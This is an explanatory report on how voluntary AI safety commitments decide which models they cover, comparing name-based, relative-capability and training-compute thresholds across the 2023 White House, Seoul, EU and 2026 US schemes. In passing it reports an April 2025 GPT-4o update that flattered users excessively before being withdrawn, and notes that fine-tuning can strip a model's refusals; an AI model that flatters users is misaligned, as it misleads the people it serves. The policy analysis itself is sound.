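# Risk-based criteria for deciding which AI models voluntary safety commitments cover

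## Voluntary commitments and the rules that set their scope

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about AI safety that a company makes without being legally required to. The companies that build the most capable AI models make these promises mostly to governments, often at a summit or a White House meeting. Since 2023, companies have made similar promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report what they can and cannot do. Under some schemes, companies also agree to let a government test models before release. Few of these promises cover every model a company makes, so each needs a scope rule, which determines which models or developers it applies to. A model within that scope is called a covered model.

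Voluntary commitments usually cover frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, though each scheme defines the term differently. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) gives the common reasons for singling out these models: their abilities may be new, people understand their risks less well, and government expertise is most useful for them.

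### The main schemes

Six schemes come up most often:

- The White House commitments of 2023. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made promises to the Biden administration in July. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.
- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments, at a summit in Seoul, to publish plans for managing severe risks. The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
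- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025. Developers may sign it as a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is itself binding.
- The US voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, under the terms in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.
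- The US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside audits, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported.
- The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. These are ten principles for responsible AI development, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland.

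The Seoul text is a good example of a full commitment. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment. They also promise to set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below it, and not develop or deploy the model if they cannot. Other commitments are to red-team models (deliberately attack them to find failures), protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, and report publicly on what their models can do.

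The September 2026 commitment deals more with how a company organises itself. Most press reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI, so the name does not limit the commitment to machines beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The signatories later agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

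The US government also gets early access to AI models through agreements with individual companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest of the six. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as a statement of human values and limits that is not intended to prescribe a regulatory system. Sources differ on whether the firms involved have committed to them. The foundation, which ran the talks, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others as participants, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls several of the same firms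 signatories.

### The parts of a scope rule

A complete scope rule has six working parts. The Seoul commitments and the framework under Executive Order 14409 fill them in quite different ways.

| Part | Question | Seoul commitments | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | What does the rule sort? | Models or systems | Models |
| Measure | Which property counts? | General capability | Cyber capability |
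| Threshold | How much of it? | Level with the most advanced models | A level that officials set with classified tests |
| Judge | Who applies the rule? | The company, by default | The director of the National Security Agency |
| Timing | When? | Throughout the model's life | While the model is under development |
| Consequence | What follows from coverage? | Risk assessment, safeguards, a published plan | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees |

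Whether a rule covers models, systems or developers needs more care than it usually gets. A model is the trained network, and a system is that network plus the software, tools and filters around it. A rule that covers developers applies duties to a whole firm. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw are agentic systems, software that lets a model operate a computer. Rules about models do not cover them, though they pose risks of their own and sometimes run on a model behind the frontier. The Seoul signatories narrowed this gap by writing "models or systems" throughout. The September 2026 commitment applies partly to developers, since a board committee belongs to a company rather than to any one model.

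Four kinds of measure are in use or under discussion for deciding which models a commitment covers, and those closer to harm are generally harder to apply. The simplest is a product's name or generation. The second is either training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, or the size of the developer. Both are easily measured proxies for risk. The third, a capability threshold, covers a model once tests show that it has reached a set level of dangerous ability. Testers often look for uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of doing harm beyond what other tools already allow. The fourth, a risk threshold, is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. An assessor who uses one may first account for safeguards, such as refusals, filters and limits on access, and then judge the residual risk.

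Thresholds can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold, such as a given test score or amount of compute, is fixed in advance and does not depend on how other models perform. A relative threshold, such as "as capable as the best current model", moves with the field, so a level of capability that meets it one year may fall short the next.

A relative threshold, set by comparison with the best current models, keeps the number of covered models small. But a model can drop out of coverage because a rival has released something better, even though it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had. It then becomes an off-frontier model, a class that also includes smaller models, specialised models and those from trailing developers. An absolute threshold continues to cover that model, along with a growing number of others. Sexton cites Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, which counted at least 30 models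 above the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and projects 357 by 2030. Sexton proposes letting officials and technical experts adjust the threshold as models change.

The measure a commitment uses determines how early a developer can tell whether a model is covered. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test abilities only once the model is at least partly trained. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to guard against theft of the weights during training or an accident inside the company.

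Who decides whether a model is covered matters most when the rule leaves room for interpretation, and many rules leave a lot. Earlier agreements gave the US standards agency NIST access to "major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The phrase refers to models but gives no measure of "major", so somebody has to decide which ones qualify. Under Executive Order 14409, secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which models are covered. The government and the leading companies met to discuss the framework in August, and Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the rules would stay confidential. A month later, a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,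 2026).

Voluntary commitments can apply the same duties to every covered model or set tiers of duties that increase with risk. Microsoft favours tiers, with more outside scrutiny as risk grows. Tiers require several thresholds, but a mistake at any one of them has smaller consequences.

The Seoul signatories use two separate thresholds. The scope threshold determines whether a model counts as frontier AI, and so whether the commitments apply to it. The risk threshold marks the level of severe risk that a company would not accept. Each company sets its own risk threshold, with input from governments where appropriate, and may base it on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company does not have to check a model against the risk threshold if the model falls below the scope threshold.

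### Two ways to get the line wrong

A scope rule can err by covering a harmless model or by missing a dangerous one. Sexton accounts for both errors when he describes the task as capturing the most concerning capabilities "without hampering frontier development".

When a commitment covers a harmless model, the developer pays for tests that find nothing and may hold back a useful product while they run. The tests also take up time that evaluators could spend on other models. Coverage can create a security risk as well. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the framework under Executive Order 14409 may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that storing such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

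If the criteria exclude a dangerous model, they can allow harm that tests and safeguards would have prevented. The developer may release the model without testing for the dangerous ability, and may not protect its weights well enough. The mistake is hardest to undo with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

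Failing to cover a dangerous model can be a much larger error than covering a safe one. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss it would then cause, *r* the share of that loss that the commitment's measures would prevent, and *c* the cost of covering the model. Coverage is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c* / (*rL*). Suppose, for illustration, that coverage costs $1 million and would halve a loss of $10 billion. Covering a model is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. Very large possible losses therefore justify a low threshold, but *r* matters just as much as *L*. If coverage means little more than a published statement, *r* is close to zero and a wide scope prevents almost no loss.

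Raising the threshold excludes more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Rule-writers can reduce both errors only with a measure that tracks danger more closely, so the choice of measure usually matters more than the exact number.

### What changes when signing is optional

Unlike a law, which applies to every developer within its reach, a voluntary commitment covers only models from developers that sign it. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven models as frontier, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Six of those seven developers were among the sixteen that signed in Seoul, and five signed the September 2026 commitment. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, signed neither, so rewording either scope rule would not bring in its model.

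Some companies stay out of voluntary commitments for reasons that have little to do with their position on safety. Microsoft and Amazon signed in Seoul. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that both attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign. In December, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond anything in the September text. The September promises do not apply to Microsoft's models, whatever its reasons for not signing.

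A company that dislikes the scope rule can also leave. Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind the September commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". A company can also stay and revise its own approach, a freedom the Seoul signatories reserved on condition that they explain the changes publicly. Drafters of a voluntary scope rule therefore face a problem that legislators do not, because a rule broad enough to cover every dangerous model may drive away the companies that make them. The resulting criteria will probably be narrow or vague, particularly where the companies write the rule themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drafted the September accord, according to press reports summarised by Stan.

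Developers that stay out of a voluntary scheme may still face consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government could use its early-access reviews to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, suggested that participation could prove close to mandatory, because companies that decline risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. The Congressional Research Service mentions a more coercive step, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Such pressure can keep American companies in a scheme they would rather leave, but it has much less effect on developers in China.

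Legislation would prevent the companies it covers from withdrawing, and the September signatories were open to it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

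## Scope by model generation or product name

The 2023 White House commitments set their scope by comparing new models with familiar products. Later schemes kept the comparison but dropped the product names, and the most recent ones use the word "frontier" with little or no explanation.

### The clauses

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives as examples of that frontier the models then on release, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

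The clause therefore excludes the five models it names, including GPT-4, and every other model on the market in July 2023. The promises about particular models did not apply to any model until somebody built a better one.

Five of the eight commitments depend on the scope clause: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, and publishing reports on what models can do. The other three, which concern sharing information about risks, research on harms to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change, do not mention models in scope. Some of the five carry extra conditions. For example, the detailed red-teaming promise applies to "major public releases of new models within scope", so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however powerful.

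When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* kept the promises almost unchanged but changed which models they covered. A model now counted if it was more powerful overall than the most advanced model the same company had produced. The change made sense because, under the July clause, a company well behind OpenAI could have signed every promise and had no covered model for years. The September text also ties risk management to each system's capabilities, but only in its preamble, not in the scope clause.

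The 2024 Seoul commitments define frontier AI in a footnote as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. AGORA warns that its plain-text copy may omit footnotes, so readers can easily miss the definition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, began with a similar definition that lacked the word "match". According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a frontier model had to "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Without "match", the definition literally excludes every existing model, because no model can exceed itself. Yet the Forum offered membership to companies that develop and deploy such models, so the founders presumably meant it more loosely.

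The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is two pages long, and Mascellino notes that one page holds the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the other page. The commitment addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but the reproduced text does not define a frontier model. Its controls apply to the companies' "models", which could mean all of a signatory's models or only its most advanced ones.

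Nvidia signed, but none of the seven models that Sexton listed as frontier in May 2026 came from Nvidia. If the controls apply only to frontier models, Nvidia may have promised nothing for now, but it has promised a lot if they apply to all of a signatory's models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, so they will have chances to write a definition.

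The Dumfries House Principles do not single out a class of models. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" among the ten headings, but neither the headings nor the Ditchley Foundation's announcement defines where the frontier begins. Most of the principles concern AI in general, but some depend on what is at stake in a decision. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Thesis9 gives the example of a right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education or security. A small, old model that helps a court decide on bail would come under that principle but fall outside the 2023 and Seoul clauses.

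### Running models through the clauses

Suppose that in late 2023 a company releases a model that outperforms its own previous model but not GPT-4. The July clause does not cover the model, because the model does not surpass the industry frontier. The September clause covers it, so a company that signed the September text has promised to red-team the model and report on it if the release is a major one. The Seoul definition, had it existed then, would have excluded the model, as the July clause does.

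Whether the September result is better depends on how the company releases the model. If people can already use GPT-4, another closed model with lower ability gives them little uplift, and testing it will probably reveal nothing new. If the company publishes the weights, people gain a model whose refusals they can train away, which GPT-4 never offered. The September clause also covers this release, but only by chance, because its coverage doesn't depend on whether the weights are open.

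Other models give different results. The table treats "current" as the day of release, a reading that the July text leaves open.

| New model | July 2023 | September 2023 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats its maker's last model but not the best on the market | Out | In | Out |
| Beats its maker's last model and equals the best on the market | Out | In | In |
| Beats everything on the market but not a stronger model that its maker keeps private | In | Out | Unclear |
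| Cheaper version of the best model on the market, slightly weaker overall | Out | Out | Probably out |

The private model in the third row exposes a gap in the September text. The July clause compares a new model with *released* models, while the September clause compares it with the best model the company has *produced*. A company could therefore build a very strong model, keep it for internal use, and release a weaker one that still beats every rival. The detailed red-teaming promise would not cover either model, because the first is not a public release and the second is weaker than the first. The company would then have made no promise to red-team the most powerful model on the market or publish a report on it.

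The September clause can also treat identical models differently. For example, one company's best model might score 50 on a general test and another's 70. If both companies then release a model that scores 60, the clause covers only the first company's, although the two new models are equally dangerous.

### Why negotiators choose labels

Defining scope by a model's name or generation is easy because nobody has to build a test, agree on a pass mark or give evaluators access to unreleased weights. Any customer or journalist can also see what a product is called, whereas outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409. If a list of names leaves out a dangerous model, critics can notice and object.

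Labels are also available early, which helps because Seoul signatories promised to assess risks, as appropriate, "before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists details that matter at this stage, including the location of the computing cluster, the security measures, and how many weeks or months evaluators will have. A company usually knows months in advance which training run is meant to produce its next flagship, so it can secure the weights and book evaluators in time.

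A summit has a fixed date, so its text cannot include a test that is not ready by then. Companies that disagree about how to measure a model's help with biological weapons can still use GPT-4 as a reference point and agree that anything more capable deserves scrutiny. The Joint Commitment required even less agreement because it did not define the frontier. Basu (2026) summed up the terms of that White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

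Labels work best for short-lived promises. If a company promises a government 30 days of access to its next flagship model before release, both sides will probably know which model that means, and the promise ends when the model is released. The 2023 signatories, by contrast, intended their commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which could take many years.

### What "current" means

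The July list was soon out of date, because OpenAI announced DALL-E 3 in September 2023 and Google introduced Gemini, the successor to PaLM 2, that December. The July text has no procedure for updating the names. How much that matters depends on whether "current" means as of July 2023 or as of the day a company releases a new model.

If the clause refers to July 2023, the named models set a fixed threshold, and the clause covers every later model that beats them. Its coverage grows every year, and by 2026 it includes models small enough to run on a laptop. The comparison also becomes harder to make. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and once a company withdraws a model completely, outsiders can compare new models only with the old model's published test scores.

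If "current" means the day of release, the named models are only examples, and the threshold rises as more powerful models are released. This reading fits the phrase "industry frontier" better, but it can make coverage very brief. Once a new model is released, it becomes part of the frontier and is no longer more powerful than every released model. This doesn't affect a promise to test before release, but it could end a continuing promise, such as rewarding people who report flaws, almost as soon as it begins.

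Since 2023, the two readings have come to cover very different sets of models. A 2026 model that is much better than GPT-4 but mediocre by current standards is covered if the comparison is with GPT-4, but not if it is with current models.

### For and against a moving line

There is a good argument for letting the scope move with the most capable general models. New abilities tend to appear in them first, so testing them is the quickest way to discover a new danger. A reassuring result can also provide evidence about dozens of weaker models. If the strongest model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a model that trails it in every relevant skill probably cannot either.

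A moving threshold also leaves demanding work to the companies best able to do it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offers a menu of practices for "a very small number of AI organisations". Some practices, such as tying safeguards to a model's growing capabilities, are not designed for less capable systems. A relative definition keeps the group small without anyone having to renegotiate a numerical threshold each year.

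But test results for the strongest model can be extended to weaker ones only when the strongest model proves safe. If it proves dangerous, the models just behind it may be dangerous too, and trailing developers may soon reach the same level. Suppose models become dangerous at 80 points on some scale. The leading model reaches 80 in January, and its developer tests it as promised. By December the best model scores 95, and a rival releases one that scores 82. The rival's model is past the danger point, but a commitment defined relative to the frontier does not cover it because it is too far behind the best model.

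Society has had eleven months to prepare, which is a reasonable argument for relative lines in the case of some cyber risks, because software companies can fix the flaws that the January model could find. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, since vaccines and other defences often take longer to develop and distribute. It also depends on somebody having acted on the January results.

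Coverage under a relative line is also hard to predict. While training a model, a developer cannot know what its rivals will release before it finishes. It might book evaluators for a model it expects to lead the field, then find that a competitor's launch has taken the model out of scope a week before release. Coverage under the September 2023 clause is easier to predict, because a company knows how good its own last model was.

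A threshold defined relative to the most advanced models would do less harm when it misses a model if it applied only to the most demanding duties. Microsoft would limit its proposed mandatory government testing to "frontier-defining models", while broader measures against misuse would include customer identity checks that vary with risk. A less advanced model could then avoid the government test but still be subject to some other precautions.

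### "Overall more powerful"

Both 2023 clauses depend on the phrase "overall more powerful" but include no way to measure it. One model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, so ranking them overall requires deciding how much each ability counts.

Consider two invented models, with A the best on the market and B about to come out:

| | Coding | Biology | Writing | Plain average | Average with coding counted twice |
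|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 80 | 78.3 | 76.3 |

B is more powerful than A on a simple average of the tests, so the July clause covers it. If coding counts twice, A is still ahead and the clause does not cover B. A stricter drafter might cover a new model only if it scores higher on every test, and B does not. A cautious drafter might cover any new model that scores higher on at least one test, as B does in biology.

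B's large lead in biology is the best reason to test it for biological risks, but under some of these methods a weaker coding score cancels that lead. A better average would not solve this problem, because one overall ranking would still be used as a proxy for several different dangers. The 2023 texts also do not specify who chooses the method, so in practice the developer can choose it, possibly after seeing the scores.

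The Seoul wording has a similar problem. It covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but does not specify whether they must do so across the board or how close counts as a match. If the best model scores 90 and a new one scores 89, the gap may be smaller than the test's error. Covering every model within a set margin of the best, such as five points, would help, but the signatories would first have to agree on a test.

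### One name, many models

Product names are an unreliable basis for comparison, even when everyone agrees on the ranking, because one name can cover several models. PaLM 2 came in four sizes, the smallest light enough to run on a phone. The Titan family included both a text generator and a model that turned text into numbers for use in search. A company checking whether its new model beats "PaLM 2" or "Titan" first has to decide which version to compare it with. The largest text generator is the sensible choice, but the July clause does not require it.

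Companies also choose version numbers for their own reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later, so a higher number did not mean a later model. If OpenAI had promised to test every new generation, it could have decided for itself whether GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 counted as one. Marketing staff may already choose a modest number to avoid raising customers' expectations, and tying safety tests to the number gives the company another reason to keep it low.

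Governments can change labels too. On the day of the Joint Commitment, Mascellino reports, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If a scope rule used the new term without defining it, readers could take it to cover all AI or only machines far beyond human ability.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew the update within days. That problem was one of tone, but an update could also increase a model's dangerous capabilities or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The 2023 commitments on red-teaming and public reports refer to "new" models, and a company could argue that an updated version of an existing product doesn't count as new.

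Fine-tuning makes the problem harder. A developer fine-tunes a model by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a task or change its behavior. This can sharply improve one skill or remove refusals while leaving general ability about the same. The result may be more dangerous than the original without being "overall more powerful", in which case neither 2023 clause covers it.

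Drafters have some better options than the name:

- **Exact weights.** Any change to the weights creates a new model. This catches every update and fine-tune, but a company that updates a product weekly would have to assess it about 50 times a year.
- **Base model.** Everything built on a covered model is covered as well. A new name then makes no difference, though the rule also takes in thousands of harmless adaptations.
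- **Material change.** A company reassesses a model when an update could have raised its risk. This follows the danger most closely, but somebody has to judge the change before the tests that would reveal its effects.

For a short voluntary text, the base model is probably the best default. A company normally knows which model it started from, and it can reuse the original assessment unless the changes affect a dangerous ability or a safeguard. This default is harder to apply to outside developers. If a small firm fine-tunes another company's open-weight model, the September 2023 clause does not make clear which of them "produced" the result, and the small firm may not have signed any commitments.

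### Specialised models

A model can be dangerous in one field even if it is useless in most others. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that they had taken a model that designs new molecules and set it to seek toxicity, which it normally avoided. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and a design is far from a usable weapon. Even so, the model was generative and plainly relevant to chemical weapons. It could not write an essay or hold a conversation, so no sensible ranking would put it above GPT-4 overall.

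The Seoul definition excludes a specialized chemistry model more directly, because it requires general-purpose ability across a wide variety of tasks. The September 2023 clause might cover the model, but only if it beat its developer's previous best model. The same chemistry model could therefore be covered at a firm that makes only chemistry models but would not be at a large company that also has a good chatbot.

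The July text partly solves this problem by naming DALL-E 2 as the comparison "in the case of image generation", since comparing an image model with a language model would have made little sense. It could have set similar comparisons for models that design molecules or find software flaws, and covered any that beat the best released model of their kind. The September text dropped the separate comparison for images, even though Adobe, which makes image software, was among the new signatories.

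A list of frontiers for specific fields would still define coverage by relative performance, so it would miss a dangerous model that ranked second in its field. It would also need new entries as developers found new uses for AI. But it would compare models only with others in the same field and cover some that a general ranking leaves out.

Model names are more useful for announcing coverage than for deciding it. A company could use some other criterion to decide which models are covered, then publish each one's name, version and release date, and add to the list when it substantially updates a model. Outsiders could then see which models the commitments cover and challenge omissions.

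## Training compute and developer size as stand-ins for risk

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used a model's training compute, sometimes combined with the size of its developer, to decide which models their rules cover. Voluntary schemes can borrow these criteria, as the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already does. Its safety measures apply to models with systemic risk under the AI Act, which presumes such risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

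### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Training a large model takes thousands of such chips running for weeks or months.

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the total before training begins:

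*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Two invented models show how the formula works:

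| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Smaller model | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The AI Act uses the first limit. The second comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and is now in California's SB 53. The larger model would therefore fall under the AI Act but not SB 53, and the smaller one would fall under neither, although it was trained on more text.

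A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and assume a 50% share in their examples. At that rate, the larger model would take about 84 days to train on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a company could properly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model whose actual compute is just over the EU limit.

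Proposals and laws differ on which operations count toward training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because researchers have measured the link between compute and performance at that stage. The EU and California also count later training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates private training data must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discards, but can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

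Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the count is also complicated for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 30 billion at a time, counting every parameter would give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU limit, while counting only the active ones would give 2.7 × 10²⁴, below it. Hooker would count them all. The EU guidelines offer the short formula only for models that use every parameter. Their general method, which counts the operations in each training pass, seems to give the lower figure.

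### Which limits stand in late 2026

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the same threshold in law.

| Rule | Model limit | Test of developer size | Position in December 2026 |
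|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

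New York reached this position in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028.

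Cooley describes these laws as a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation. The federal framework of June 2026 selects models by their cyber capability and did not bring back a compute limit.

### Why regulators chose compute

Training compute is one of the few properties of a model that a developer knows before training it, so the developer can secure its computers before there are any weights to steal.

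Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud company can see how much hardware a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data. This is particularly useful for a voluntary scheme, which has no inspectors, but it works less well when the developer owns its data centres.

Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, which tends to give them more potential for misuse. Heim and Koessler say that none of these links is perfect, so compute is only a crude proxy for risk. But a developer using a given set of methods cannot easily reduce compute without making its model worse, whereas it might deliberately lower a benchmark score while losing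 little of value.

Finally, a high compute threshold leaves out most universities and small companies because they can't afford such large training runs, so they don't need a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

California's law requires a yearly review of definitions that considers several of these advantages. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if a definition covers it, how complex that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over most alternatives, regardless of the evidence about risk.

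### How many models pass each limit

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because companies keep building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) tries to forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. It fits its forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models.

The forecast starts with the total computing power available for AI, which is projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. It then divides the training share among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. The forecast was run 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about how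 much compute the largest model would take.

The table gives the middle estimate for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its ranges. This is limited support, because they partly based the method's assumptions on the same years. The database also leaves out obscure models, which lowers the forecast, especially for models far behind the leaders. But some of the models counted may never go on sale in Europe, so the EU figures could overstate regulators' workload.

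In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above the higher limit, 10²⁶, at "a handful", with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2026 figure is near or below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, but the true number may be higher because companies now seldom publish the details that outsiders need to estimate compute.

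The EU also has a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI found at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be above it. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP mainly have documentation and copyright duties, so a wide scope is less burdensome there.

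A relative compute limit would keep the number of new models covered each year steady. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The drawback is that the limit rises as the largest run grows. Once somebody completes a run above 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would no longer cover a new model trained with as much compute as the larger example above.

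### Where compute and danger part ways

The smaller example, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below even the EU compute limit, so that limit would miss it even if it performed like a much larger model. There are at least four ways it could do so.

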